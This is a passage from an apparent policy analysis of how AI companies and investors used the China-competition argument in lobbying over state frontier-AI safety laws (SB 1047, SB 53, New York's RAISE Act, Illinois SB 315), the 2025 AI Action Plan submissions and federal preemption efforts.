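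Others wrote about American leadership in general. The NVCA (2024), which represents venture capital investors, said the bill could "undermine America's global leadership in AI". The California Chamber's veto request, which NVCA and CCIA also signed, came closest to the full competition argument without naming China. It warned that the bill "opens the door for other countries to dominate the future of AI", and that those countries might not follow the same rules. That sentence contains premises 3 and 4, but the Chamber gave no evidence for either. Most of the letter was about liability, identity checks for customers who rent large amounts of computing power, and the bill's use of model size to measure danger. The Chamber also said the bill demanded "unrealistic guarantees", though it acknowledged later in the letter that the text asked for "reasonable care", a lower standard.

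In its August letter, which mentioned China once, OpenAI cited national security as a reason to leave regulation of frontier models to the federal government. It said states should limit themselves to issues like hiring bias, deepfakes and data centers. To argue that the bill would harm California, it quoted Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or decline to release models in the state.

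| Document (2024) | Mention of China | Wider appeal to security or leadership |
|---|---|---|
| Letters from Meta and Google | None in the passages that reporters quoted | None in those passages |
| stopsb1047.com | Yes, as the direct result of the bill | The China claim itself |
| Andreessen Horowitz, August 2 | Yes, in explaining the bad timing and as a place developers might go | America's position as technology leader |
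| Zoe Lofgren, August 7 | No | "U.S. competitiveness in AI", because of open models |
| OpenAI, August 21 | Once | National security, as a reason for federal control |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce, August 22 | No | American progress in AI, without a rival |
| NetChoice and others, August | No | None; Europe as a warning |
| California Chamber of Commerce, September 6 | No, only "other countries" | Other countries might dominate AI |

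### Anthropic's letters and Wiener's reply

Anthropic, which competes directly with OpenAI and would have had the same duties, took a different position. In July it offered to support the bill if lawmakers made several changes, including dropping the Frontier Model Division. After the August amendments it wrote that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though parts remained "concerning or ambiguous to us", as West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reported. Though not quite an endorsement, this is evidence against premise 3, because a company with the same Chinese rivals as OpenAI thought it could accept the bill's specific duties. But Anthropic's lobbying was not entirely consistent. Earlier that summer, Transformer had reported that every major AI company, including Anthropic, was either lobbying against the bill or belonged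 to a trade group that was.

Wiener agreed with OpenAI that national security mattered, but he argued that the bill would strengthen it and that Congress had not acted, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. Payment Expert's *CA Senator defends 'highly reasonable' SB 1047 AI bill against OpenAI concerns* (2024) reports that he also cited support from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI center, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological programs. Their support weakens the idea that people who care about national security must oppose safety rules, although two former officials cannot speak for the Pentagon.

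Wiener answered the threat that companies would leave by pointing to California's 2018 privacy law. He told startup founders that technology companies had said then that "everyone was going to leave California", and that it did not happen. He also argued that voluntary promises were not enough, because nobody knows who will run these companies in five years or what profit pressures they will face.

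### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, objecting mainly to how it chose which models to regulate. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill ignored where a company used its model and would apply the same strict standards to a large model doing something basic as to one making critical decisions or handling sensitive data.

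The message does not mention China or any foreign competitor. Newsom worried about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement", but he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He also rejected OpenAI's main argument. He wrote "I disagree" in response to those who said California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI, and added that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing.

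Newsom's reasons for the veto resemble other arguments in the opponents' letters. Three weeks earlier, the California Chamber had made nearly the same point, that equating size with risk would leave cheaper dangerous models unchecked. Lofgren had written that she supported rules "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and the same words appear in the veto message. Newsom may not have taken the phrase from her, but the message closely follows her demand for evidence. He did not repeat the Chamber's warning about other countries or Andreessen Horowitz's warning about China.

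Newsom may have had reasons for the veto that he did not give in his public message. In May he had told an audience that California must remain a leader in AI and that overregulation could put it in "a perilous position", a remark the Chamber quoted back to him. In *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*, *Fortune* called the Andreessen Horowitz partner's campaign a "winning crusade" (Brice, 2024). Investors may well have influenced the decision, but that does not show which of their arguments persuaded him.

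### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom asked several academics to study the risks of leading models. One was Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047. The group, called the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on June 17, 2025. In July, Wiener rewrote a smaller bill, SB 53, to follow the report's recommendations, and Newsom signed it that September.

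SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. It addresses "catastrophic risk", which The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. SB 1047 would have forbidden a company to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The main change in SB 53 is that each company decides for itself what risk is acceptable, and must publish that standard and follow it. SB 53 also drops the earlier bill's liability for harm, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted while the new bill was pending. Brookings found that much of the law codifies what major companies already claim to do.

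SB 53 kept the size threshold that Newsom had criticized in SB 1047, defining a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The threshold seems to have mattered less to him in 2024 than the weight of the duties attached to it, since the duties changed most between the two bills. The working group may instead have persuaded him that a size threshold was acceptable.

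New York followed a similar path in less time. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores, passed the legislature in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed certain risks. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December closely resembled California's law. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* lists the New York law's duties as transparency reports, safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection, with no ban. R Street, a free-market think tank, still put the weaker law on its list of the ten worst state AI policies, and the super PAC Leading the Future spent against Bores when he ran for Congress.

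Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before the legislature passed it. Andreessen Horowitz opposed both states' bills, mostly on constitutional grounds. The firm's paper *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) argues that Congress should govern the national AI market and that states should police harmful uses within their borders. It also argues that the California and New York proposals imposed costs far outside those states, and that these costs greatly outweighed the local benefits.

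The objection that state laws reach too far is hard to combine with the claim that they fail because they bind only Americans. They reach beyond state borders because they apply to any developer with users in the state, including, at least on paper, Chinese developers. A company could reply that only Americans will comply in practice, as OpenAI did in its 2025 letter to Newsom. That letter was the clearest example of a developer using competition with China as an argument during the fight over SB 53. OpenAI had also asked the White House that year for relief from state laws altogether.

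### Illinois

Illinois went further than California or New York and met less resistance. SB 315 passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 in May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. It includes most of the requirements in California's law and adds the country's first requirement for annual audits by independent firms. Most of it takes effect in 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Pritzker said at the signing that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

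OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the Illinois bill. This was a change for OpenAI, which in 2024 had objected to states regulating frontier models at all. It now praised the law as one of the strongest in the country and said the three states were creating a "de facto national framework". OpenAI could fairly say that Congress had still not acted and that three similar laws are not much of a patchwork. But if state rules threatened the American lead in 2024, it is hard to see why a state law that added audits would not.

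The objections reporters recorded were about the audits. TechNet, a trade group, said that auditors would have to make subjective judgments without national standards (Schweikert, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, 2026). The American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups, told lawmakers at a hearing that audits were too expensive for companies with few or no lawyers (Shaw Local, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, 2026). TechNet's point is serious, but the startups' is weak because only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to hire auditors.

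Some groups that usually distrust regulation now support this lighter kind of law. John Bailey compared the three states' laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for AEI, a think tank that generally favors free markets. He called mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### How far the China claim shaped the outcomes

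Opponents got results when they objected to something specific. Lawmakers changed the perjury clause after opponents attacked it, and SB 53 and RAISE left out liability, which opponents had also attacked. But opponents who claimed that a bill would help China rarely said which duty would do so, so lawmakers couldn't amend the bill in response. They could only drop it or ignore the claim.

Timing is also evidence against a large role for China. DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 led to new calls for deregulation. If fear of China had been behind Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, he should have found it harder to sign a safety law after R1 than before it, yet he signed SB 53 eight months after the release. SB 53 asked much less of developers, however, and a bill as strict as SB 1047 might have failed in 2025 because of DeepSeek. The comparison suggests only that the fear was too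 weak to stop a modest law.

The claim about competition with China probably suited Washington better than Sacramento. Transformer's *The "ethics vs safety" fight misses the real enemy* quotes a 2024 *Politico* report that companies were spending tens of millions of dollars to block strict federal rules and "get lawmakers to worry about China instead". Members of Congress are responsible for defense and trade, while a governor is judged on jobs and the state budget. Newsom opened his veto message by boasting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The California Chamber had warned him that the bill would send investment to technology hubs "both inside and outside the U.S." A company that moved to Texas would cost California as much tax revenue as one that moved abroad, so a governor could worry about losing companies without thinking about China.

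## What developers asked for in the 2025 AI Action Plan submissions

In 2024, developers and investors lobbied California's governor, who worried mainly about the state's economy. In February 2025, the White House asked them how the United States could stay dominant in AI, and several focused their answers on competition with China.

### The request and its setting

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office. R1 worked through problems in steps before answering, as OpenAI's strongest models did, and anyone could download its weights for free. A day later Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling Trump that America must win the "AI war". Scale AI was a Pentagon supplier and stood to gain if the government saw AI as a war to be won.

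Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI and on January 23 signed his own, which told officials to write an AI action plan. On February 6 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public what the plan should contain. The official page of responses, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, describes the aim as finding actions that would "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and keep burdensome requirements from hampering private companies. (NITRD is the federal program that coordinates computing research.)

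The law firm Mintz (2025) reported that 8,755 comments had arrived by the March 15 deadline. The government eventually posted 10,068, even after removing duplicates and irrelevant ones.

Officials had made their priorities public before the submissions were due. In February, Vice President JD Vance said in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) reported two days before the deadline that the administration had made beating China a major priority. A company that mentioned China may have feared it or may have been appealing to the administration, so its requests are better evidence of what it wanted than its references to China.

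### DeepSeek as a lobbying argument

Several submitters cited DeepSeek to support different policies. OpenAI used it to argue for relief from state laws and for a right to train on copyrighted work. Meta used it to argue against limits on open models, and Anthropic used it to argue for government testing. According to TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan*, the Center for Data Innovation saw DeepSeek's R1 model as a sign that China could innovate despite American chip controls. OpenAI wanted to keep those controls on China and possibly extend them.

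The release of R1 was reasonable evidence that China is close behind, one premise of the competition argument. Lehane made this point carefully in OpenAI's submission, writing that R1 was at best on par with several American models and mattered mainly as a gauge of the competition. But a strong Chinese model doesn't show how much a state safety law would slow an American company.

In *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025), Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) claimed R1 had shown that "failing to prioritize competitiveness may slow American AI development". R1 did not show this. When DeepSeek released it, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and Colorado's law on high-risk AI was not due to take effect until 2026, so if American developers lost ground to DeepSeek, a state safety law was not the cause.

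Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, had tied the two together even more directly in February, when he told Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025) that DeepSeek's release was a "Sputnik moment" and that a patchwork of state laws would prevent the national strategy it called for. Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957, shocked Americans into thinking they had fallen behind. Washington responded mostly with public money and new agencies, including NASA, so the example supports Perault's call for a national strategy much better than his objection to state rules.

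Casey Newton wrote in his newsletter Platformer (*America crafts an AI action plan*) that OpenAI and Meta had invoked DeepSeek to justify policies they had lobbied for before anyone had heard of it. OpenAI's own account supports him. OpenAI (2025) described its March proposals as building on its Economic Blueprint, a policy paper published on January 13, a week before DeepSeek released R1. Only the copyright request was an update. R1 may have made the other requests more urgent, but it was not the original reason for them.

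Some of the ideas date back to July 2024, when Sam Altman published an article in *The Washington Post* about a choice between a democratic and an authoritarian future for AI. He asked for better security at AI companies, more data centers and power plants, a trade policy for AI that he called commercial diplomacy, and new international arrangements to set norms for safe development. He did not ask for relief from state laws or help with copyright. Lehane's submission in March 2025 gave international norms only two lines, which asked officials to represent American companies' interests in standards bodies and encourage foreign regulators to adopt "pro-growth" safety policies.

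### OpenAI's five requests

Lehane opened his 15-page submission by listing four "strategic advantages" that China has over the United States. As an authoritarian state, it can quickly marshal data, energy, talent and money. Through the Belt and Road Initiative, its program of infrastructure projects abroad, it can press poorer countries to adopt Chinese AI. The other two advantages on the list come from democracies' own laws, namely American state laws on AI and copyright rules that don't clearly permit AI training.

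**Relief from state laws.** Lehane put the number of proposed state bills at 781, and Meyer (2025), in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, gave R Street's figure of 741 from the week before. Both totals include bills on matters such as discrimination by AI systems, which have little to do with how a company trains a frontier model. When Lehane described the protection he wanted, he named only state rules on "frontier model security", and his one example was SB 1047, which had been vetoed almost six months earlier. It is unclear from the text whether OpenAI wanted relief from all 781 bills or only from the few that resembled SB 1047.

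In return, companies would join a voluntary partnership with the federal government, share what they learned about risks, and give officials some access to their models. The government would test American and foreign models, share classified intelligence about threats, and offer the companies liability protection and easier routes to federal contracts. Lehane suggested that a "reimagined" AI Safety Institute, the federal body that tested models, might run the partnership.

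The trade has merits. Federal agencies know things about weapons that no state regulator does, and companies would have a reason to join, since those that declined would presumably still have to obey state law. But Lehane proposed no minimum duty for participants and didn't say what would happen if a test found a model dangerous. Meyer also pointed out that most of the leading developers, including OpenAI, had already volunteered for such testing under Biden, so the government would have given up state laws in exchange for testing it was already getting.

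Seven months before its submission, OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 on the grounds that the federal government should regulate frontier models. Now it asked the federal government not to impose rules either. OpenAI argued that state laws bind American companies and not Chinese ones, but the same argument applied to the federal rules it used to favor. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that overriding state laws would require an act of Congress, so the most the White House could offer was political support.

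Biden's AI diffusion rule, issued in January 2025, sorted countries into three tiers for chip exports. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced American chips freely, most countries faced caps, and China and a few others could buy none. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers but admit many more countries to the top one if they committed to "democratic AI principles", and to remove any caps in that tier.

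Lehane's claim about China concerned diffusion in the ordinary sense, the spread of a country's AI products and hardware through the world's economies. He argued that if America did not supply other countries, China would. He described these countries as a "total addressable market" and a "serviceable addressable market", terms startups use when pitching to investors. OpenAI would gain customers and places to build data centers.

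OpenAI would also gain protection from a competitor. Lehane asked for coordinated global bans on Huawei's chips. For data centers in top-tier countries, he suggested a ban on Chinese models that violate users' privacy or create security risks, which many readers took to mean DeepSeek's. His concerns were legitimate, since Chinese law can compel DeepSeek to hand over user data. But DeepSeek was giving away a product that competed with one OpenAI sold. Lehane also complained that DeepSeek's models more readily explained how to commit fraud and steal intellectual property. That complaint supports testing models and setting standards for them, which is roughly what SB 1047's supporters had wanted.

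Authors, record labels and other rights holders were suing AI companies for copying their work to train models. The companies replied that this was fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Lehane wrote in the submission that Chinese developers would use copyrighted work whatever the law said, and that if American companies could not, "the race for AI is effectively over" and America would lose.

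The underlying argument is stronger than the one against state safety laws. Text is a direct input to training, so losing access to much of it would probably make a model worse, whereas nobody has shown that publishing a safety plan does. The argument is weak where it assumes that American companies would have to go without data they couldn't use for free, since they could pay for it. Newton called it "absurd" to suggest that America would immediately lose if it had to license data. More than 400 Hollywood figures made a similar point in a letter to the White House. Andrews's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI action plan* reports that they noted the companies had the resources to reach agreements.

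Google warned in its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025) that licensing means unpredictable and lengthy negotiations with data holders. No company could negotiate with everyone who has ever posted on the open web. A startup might not be able to afford licenses, but OpenAI, which had announced a $500 billion commitment to data centers in January, could presumably pay large publishers for their archives. Lehane argues that enforcement would gain creators little, but he ignores the money American companies would owe them.

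The request had some support outside the industry. In *Copyright and the AI Action Plan*, Sag (2025), a law professor at Emory University, urged the government to be ready to act if the courts rejected fair use for AI training. Lehane's requests were also milder than his warning. He wanted officials to monitor the lawsuits and weigh in where necessary, resist foreign copyright rules, and open more government data. The government's support in court would have been valuable to a company facing those lawsuits even without a race with China.

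**Infrastructure.** Lehane warned that if America moved too slowly, hundreds of billions of dollars waiting to be invested in AI would go to projects "backed and shaped by the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party). He asked for government guarantees, tax credits and loans, faster permits for power lines, and economic zones where a national security waiver could exempt projects from environmental review. He also wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to move data centers up the queue for turbines and transformers. OpenAI would get cheaper capital and faster power, and taxpayers would take on part of the risk.

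In October, after the administration asked for more comments, Lehane (2025) backed up this claim with figures. He wrote that China added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 while the United States added 51, and called the difference an "electron gap". This is the best-documented of OpenAI's China claims, and electricity does limit how fast companies can build data centers. But China added that capacity for its whole economy, so the figure does not measure how much power its AI developers have. The remedy he proposed, 100 gigawatts of new American capacity a year, would also serve far more than AI.

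Lehane wrote that American agencies should buy AI faster because China has ambitious targets for using it in its administration and military. He complained that federal security approval for cloud software takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the private sector. Any vendor could fairly make that complaint, regardless of competition with China. His suggested criteria for a faster path included US incorporation and having developed a model that ranks in the top 20 of a recognized test. OpenAI would easily meet these criteria, but a small firm that builds software on another company's model would not. He also asked the government to pay for custom models trained on classified data and for the computing power to run them.

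### What the other companies asked for

Just Security, a law and policy journal, found concern over China's progress in nearly every submission it compared. However, far fewer companies gave China as the reason for rejecting a particular rule.

In its submission, Google asked the administration to support federal preemption of state laws on frontier models, arguing that a "fragmented regulatory environment" would slow development. It wrote of a "global AI competition" but named China only in a passage on patents. There, it complained that foreign entities, including Chinese ones, held a growing share of American AI patents and could use badly granted ones to block American companies. It therefore wanted easier ways to challenge patents, which would help Google against American patent owners as well as Chinese ones.

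Google also asked that developers not be liable when customers misuse their models, and that foreign governments accept safety tests done by a company's home government. On federal purchasing, it wrote that some older technologies the government relies on pose an "unacceptable national security risk", and it objected to unfair licensing and bundling. Google did not name Microsoft, but Microsoft appears to be the target, which would make this a security argument against an American competitor rather than a Chinese one.

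Meta had not published its submission by the deadline, but it gave a copy to Newton. Most of it defended open models. Meta warned that export controls on them would take America out of the race and let companies like DeepSeek set the standard for the world. Giving models away is a sensible strategy if the goal is for most of the world to build on American models, but it also gives China the weights, which undermines the strategy if the goal is to have the most capable models. Newton noted that researchers had used Meta's Llama to build applications for the Chinese military, which Meta did not mention. Meta also wanted Trump to declare by executive order that AI training is fair use.

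In a February blog post about the diffusion rule, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that capping chip exports to many fast-growing markets would undermine American leadership in AI and widen the trade deficit. *Microsoft warns AI export controls threaten US leadership* (WorldECR, 2025) summarized his warning as saying that the rule could inadvertently benefit China. But Smith supported the requirement that advanced chips go only into data centers the government had certified as secure, and he wanted more money to enforce it. He said Chinese companies were renting computing power from small providers in Asia and the Middle East that asked few questions. Enforcing the requirement would close that loophole and also remove some of Microsoft's smaller competitors.

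Andreessen Horowitz was as worried about large American companies as about China. It argued that rules on model development would overwhelm startups with no lawyers on staff, and that without startups America would lose its lead. It wanted the same split between federal and state powers that its paper on the Commerce Clause defends. It also supported some government help, proposing a public institute that would lend startups computing power and data.

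The trade groups mostly relied on the patchwork argument. TechNet (2025), which represents technology executives, asked for a moratorium on state laws about frontier model development until the country adopts national standards. That was narrower than the ten-year moratorium Congress later considered. TechNet's introduction cited China's 2030 goal and the success of Alibaba's models, but its passage on state laws did not mention China. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, wanted a federal law with "strong preemption" because companies had struggled with differing state privacy laws.

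Some requests had little to do with AI. NetChoice wanted the administration to settle antitrust cases against large AI investors, including one over Google's search business, which it blamed on Biden. Lima-Strong (2025) pointed out in *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* that the Justice Department filed the search case during Trump's first term.

The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, wrote to the same office on March 14. It asked for research on how to measure what AI models can do, government testbeds for national security risks, and cooperation with foreign testing bodies such as Britain's (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). It said the country had to manage AI's risks to enjoy its benefits. It did not ask for preemption or name China. The Forum's job is technical research, so its silence on state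 laws is not surprising. Still, companies that were individually asking for less regulation jointly told the government that the science of AI safety was "still nascent" and needed public investment.

| Submitter | Main request on rules | Reason given | Is China named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Relief from state laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation; fair use for training | State and copyright rules bind American developers but not Chinese ones | Yes, throughout |
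| Google | Preemption of state laws on frontier models; no liability for misuse by customers | Fragmented rules slow development | Only on patents |
| Meta | No export controls on open models; fair use by executive order | Chinese open models would become the world's standard | Yes |
| Microsoft (blog post) | More countries exempt from chip caps | Caps hurt American leadership and trade | Yes |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Federal lead on models; rules on harmful uses, not development | Compliance costs hurt startups, which America needs to stay ahead | Yes |
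| TechNet | Moratorium on state frontier-model laws until national standards exist | Patchwork | Yes, but not on state laws |
| Business Roundtable | Federal law with strong preemption | Patchwork, as with privacy | Not in the passages Just Security quoted |
| NetChoice | End antitrust cases; federal privacy law overriding state ones | None in Lima-Strong's summary | Not in that summary |
| Frontier Model Forum | Government testing, measurement research and standards | The science is young and government has unique expertise | No |

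Newton counted one use of the word "safety" in each of the OpenAI and Google submissions and none in Meta's. He undercounted OpenAI's, which used it at least three times, but one use was in the name of the AI Safety Institute and the others were in lines about standards bodies and foreign regulators.

### What the July plan adopted

The White House released its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, on July 23, 2025. The plan gave the industry less than it wanted on state laws. It did not preempt them, since only Congress could do that, and the Senate had rejected a moratorium three weeks earlier. The plan told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funds, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state rules interfered with its work. It also said that Washington should not interfere with prudent state laws. The plan put some pressure on states,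 but it did not protect developers from laws that states chose to keep.

Officials adopted the testing in OpenAI's proposed trade but not the liability shield that companies wanted in return. The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June, would work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. It would also examine Chinese models.

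The administration had already announced in May that it would rescind the diffusion rule, which was closer to Google's complaint about the rule than to OpenAI's proposal to keep its structure. The July plan did adopt the broader idea that America should supply the world, with a program to export packages of American chips, models and software to allies. It also called for tighter enforcement of chip controls.

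The plan met developers' requests most fully on infrastructure and government adoption of AI. In it, the administration promised faster permits for data centers and power projects, and told agencies to give employees access to frontier models where these would help their work. It also encouraged open models, as Meta had hoped. But the government would buy only from developers whose models it considered free of ideological bias, a condition neither OpenAI nor Google had asked for. Lehane welcomed the plan's attention to energy, but in October he was still asking for tax credits for data centers and for federal loans and guarantees.

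The plan contained nothing on fair use, although OpenAI had made its most dramatic claim about China when arguing about copyright. In his speech at the launch, Trump sided with the companies, saying that developers could not be expected to pay for every article or book their models learned from. The speech did not bind the courts hearing the pending copyright cases.

### Why matching text does not prove influence

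Matches between the submissions and the plan do not show that developers influenced it, because officials had chosen their direction before the comments arrived. Trump's January order had already made AI dominance the goal and burdensome rules the obstacle. A company that repeated these positions in March would have found them in the July plan even if nobody had read its submission.

Many groups also asked for the same things. R Street, a think tank, said in *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* that the plan closely aligned with its own priorities. Andreessen Horowitz, Meta and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, all wanted support for open models. The plan's promise to expand a shared computing resource for researchers matched a request from Encode, a youth advocacy group that also wanted stronger protection for AI whistleblowers.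 Such matches do not prove that any group, including industry lobbyists, influenced the plan.

Even when the wording of two proposals is close, it is hard to tell where it originated. On March 11 TechNet proposed that companies share "learnings and access, where appropriate" in exchange for federal rules that would preempt state laws that "bog down innovation". Two days later Lehane used nearly the same phrases. Someone probably shared a draft, but the dates do not show who wrote it first. Google and OpenAI both stated that officials could reuse their submissions without attribution, so the government could also copy text without readers knowing.

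Later praise for the plan from companies and their lobbyists is also weak evidence that the government took their advice, because they have good reason to praise a government they want to sell to or persuade. Meta's Joel Kaplan called the plan "incredibly important" on television, as Fox Business' *America 'going to win' AI race against China, Trump declares* reported. In September, Meta's *Accelerating AI Adoption Across the Federal Government* (2025) described a deal to supply agencies with Llama as supporting the plan's objectives. In October, Richards (2025) expressed the US Chamber of Commerce's strong support for the plan, and NetChoice (2025) commended its warning about a 50-state patchwork.

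Drafts of the plan, meeting records or testimony from the people who wrote it would be much better evidence. Influence may also have come through appointments. Michael Kratsios, who had worked for Wang at Scale AI, was running OSTP when the plan came out, and Sriram Krishnan had come to the White House from Andreessen Horowitz. Both may well have held the industry's views on China and regulation before any company wrote to them.

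## The campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws

The AI industry was pressing for federal preemption of state AI laws by March 2025, when OpenAI asked for relief from them. The Senate refused to block the laws, and three weeks later the White House left them in force in its July 2025 plan. After the Senate's refusal, supporters tried again with an executive order, a White House proposal for legislation and a bipartisan House bill. Companies and investors meanwhile spent heavily on advertisements and elections.

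### Altman's testimony in May 2025

On May 8, 2025, Sam Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, later led the Senate effort to stop states from regulating AI. Cruz asked about a European-style system in which the government approves AI before its release, and Altman said it would be "disastrous." AppleInsider, drawing on a *Financial Times* report, described his answer more broadly, as saying it would be "disastrous" to regulate AI companies. Altman also told senators that developers would struggle to comply with 50 sets of state rules, and that America's lead over China was hard to measure but not large.

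The competition argument is strongest against prior approval, because waiting for an official to approve a model directly delays its developer. But no state required prior approval, and even SB 1047 would not have. In May 2023, Altman had asked Congress for a federal agency to license the most capable models, which is close to the system he now called disastrous. Chinese models had improved a great deal in those two years, which may explain part of his change of position, but OpenAI also had many more products that a regulator could delay.

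### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans put the moratorium on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill, a large tax and spending package that the House passed that month. They chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, under a procedure called reconciliation, without Democratic votes. Provisions in such a bill have to concern federal money, so Cruz proposed in the Senate that states regulating AI could lose federal funding for rural broadband.

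INCOMPAS, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, lobbied for the measure. Its chief executive, former congressman Chip Pickering, called it "the right policy at the right time for American leadership" and "equally important in the race against China". The four companies declined to comment to the *Financial Times*. Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, relied more on the patchwork argument. He said the world's leading country for innovation should not fall behind on AI, and that 50 legal frameworks would obviously be an impediment. Neither Pickering nor Tillis named a state law that had slowed a developer.

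On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Tillis cast the only vote to keep it.

### Why the China claim did not carry the Senate

Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress, and most of them accepted that the United States was in a race with China. The moratorium failed because many Republicans had objections that the argument about China did not resolve.

Some Republicans objected on the grounds of states' rights. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for the House bill and later admitted that she had not read the moratorium provision. She called it "a violation of state rights" and said it was potentially dangerous to restrict states for ten years when nobody knew what AI would be able to do. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to remove the moratorium. These governors had signed AI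 laws, and Cruz's version also threatened their broadband funding. A governor could want America to beat China and still want to keep a state law against deepfakes.

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state has a law against unauthorized AI imitations of musicians, cared most about protecting children and artists. She agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions for such laws, then withdrew her support because she thought the text still left children and artists exposed. She argued that Congress should pass its own protections before blocking those of the states.

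The moratorium's breadth made the China claim hard to defend. The competition argument is about how fast the companies that train the most capable models can move, but the moratorium would also have stopped states from enforcing laws on cloned voices, hiring software and chatbots for children. Few people would believe, for example, that a Tennessee law on imitating singers helps Chinese developers catch up. Supporters could have made a better case for a measure limited to frontier models, such as the one TechNet had requested in March.

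The 99–1 vote overstates the opposition to preemption. After Blackburn withdrew her support, the moratorium no longer had the votes to survive, and its supporters, including Cruz, joined the majority in removing it.

### Executive Order 14365

That autumn, Republican leaders tried and failed to attach preemption to the annual defense bill. Trump wrote on social media in November that China would easily catch up if the United States did not adopt one federal standard. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365.

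A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relies on lawsuits and money. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), Trump told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for "non-deployment" funds from BEAD, the federal program that pays for broadband networks. These funds are the money left over once a state has paid for its networks. This threat resembles the one Cruz had failed to get through the Senate, but with less money at stake.

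Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, wrote that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The task force has to persuade judges that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. Fear of losing to China is not in itself grounds for either claim, although courts have sometimes struck down state laws that interfered with foreign policy. The constitutional case more closely resembles Andreessen Horowitz's argument that California and New York were regulating other states' commerce.

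On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement that makes another argument for preemption. Under the statement, a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the commission cannot preempt state law.

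Colorado changed its law before any court could rule. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI had both sued over the 2024 act, which required companies to assess whether their AI systems discriminate. In May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the public. EPIC said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have sped up the change, but legislators had already postponed the act before Trump signed his order, so the order was not the only cause.

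In Utah, the administration stopped a state AI bill with a letter. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google, had introduced a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a House committee without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate. The dispute does not seem to have hurt Fiefia with Utah's Republican voters. He beat a sitting state senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote.

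### The White House framework of March 2026

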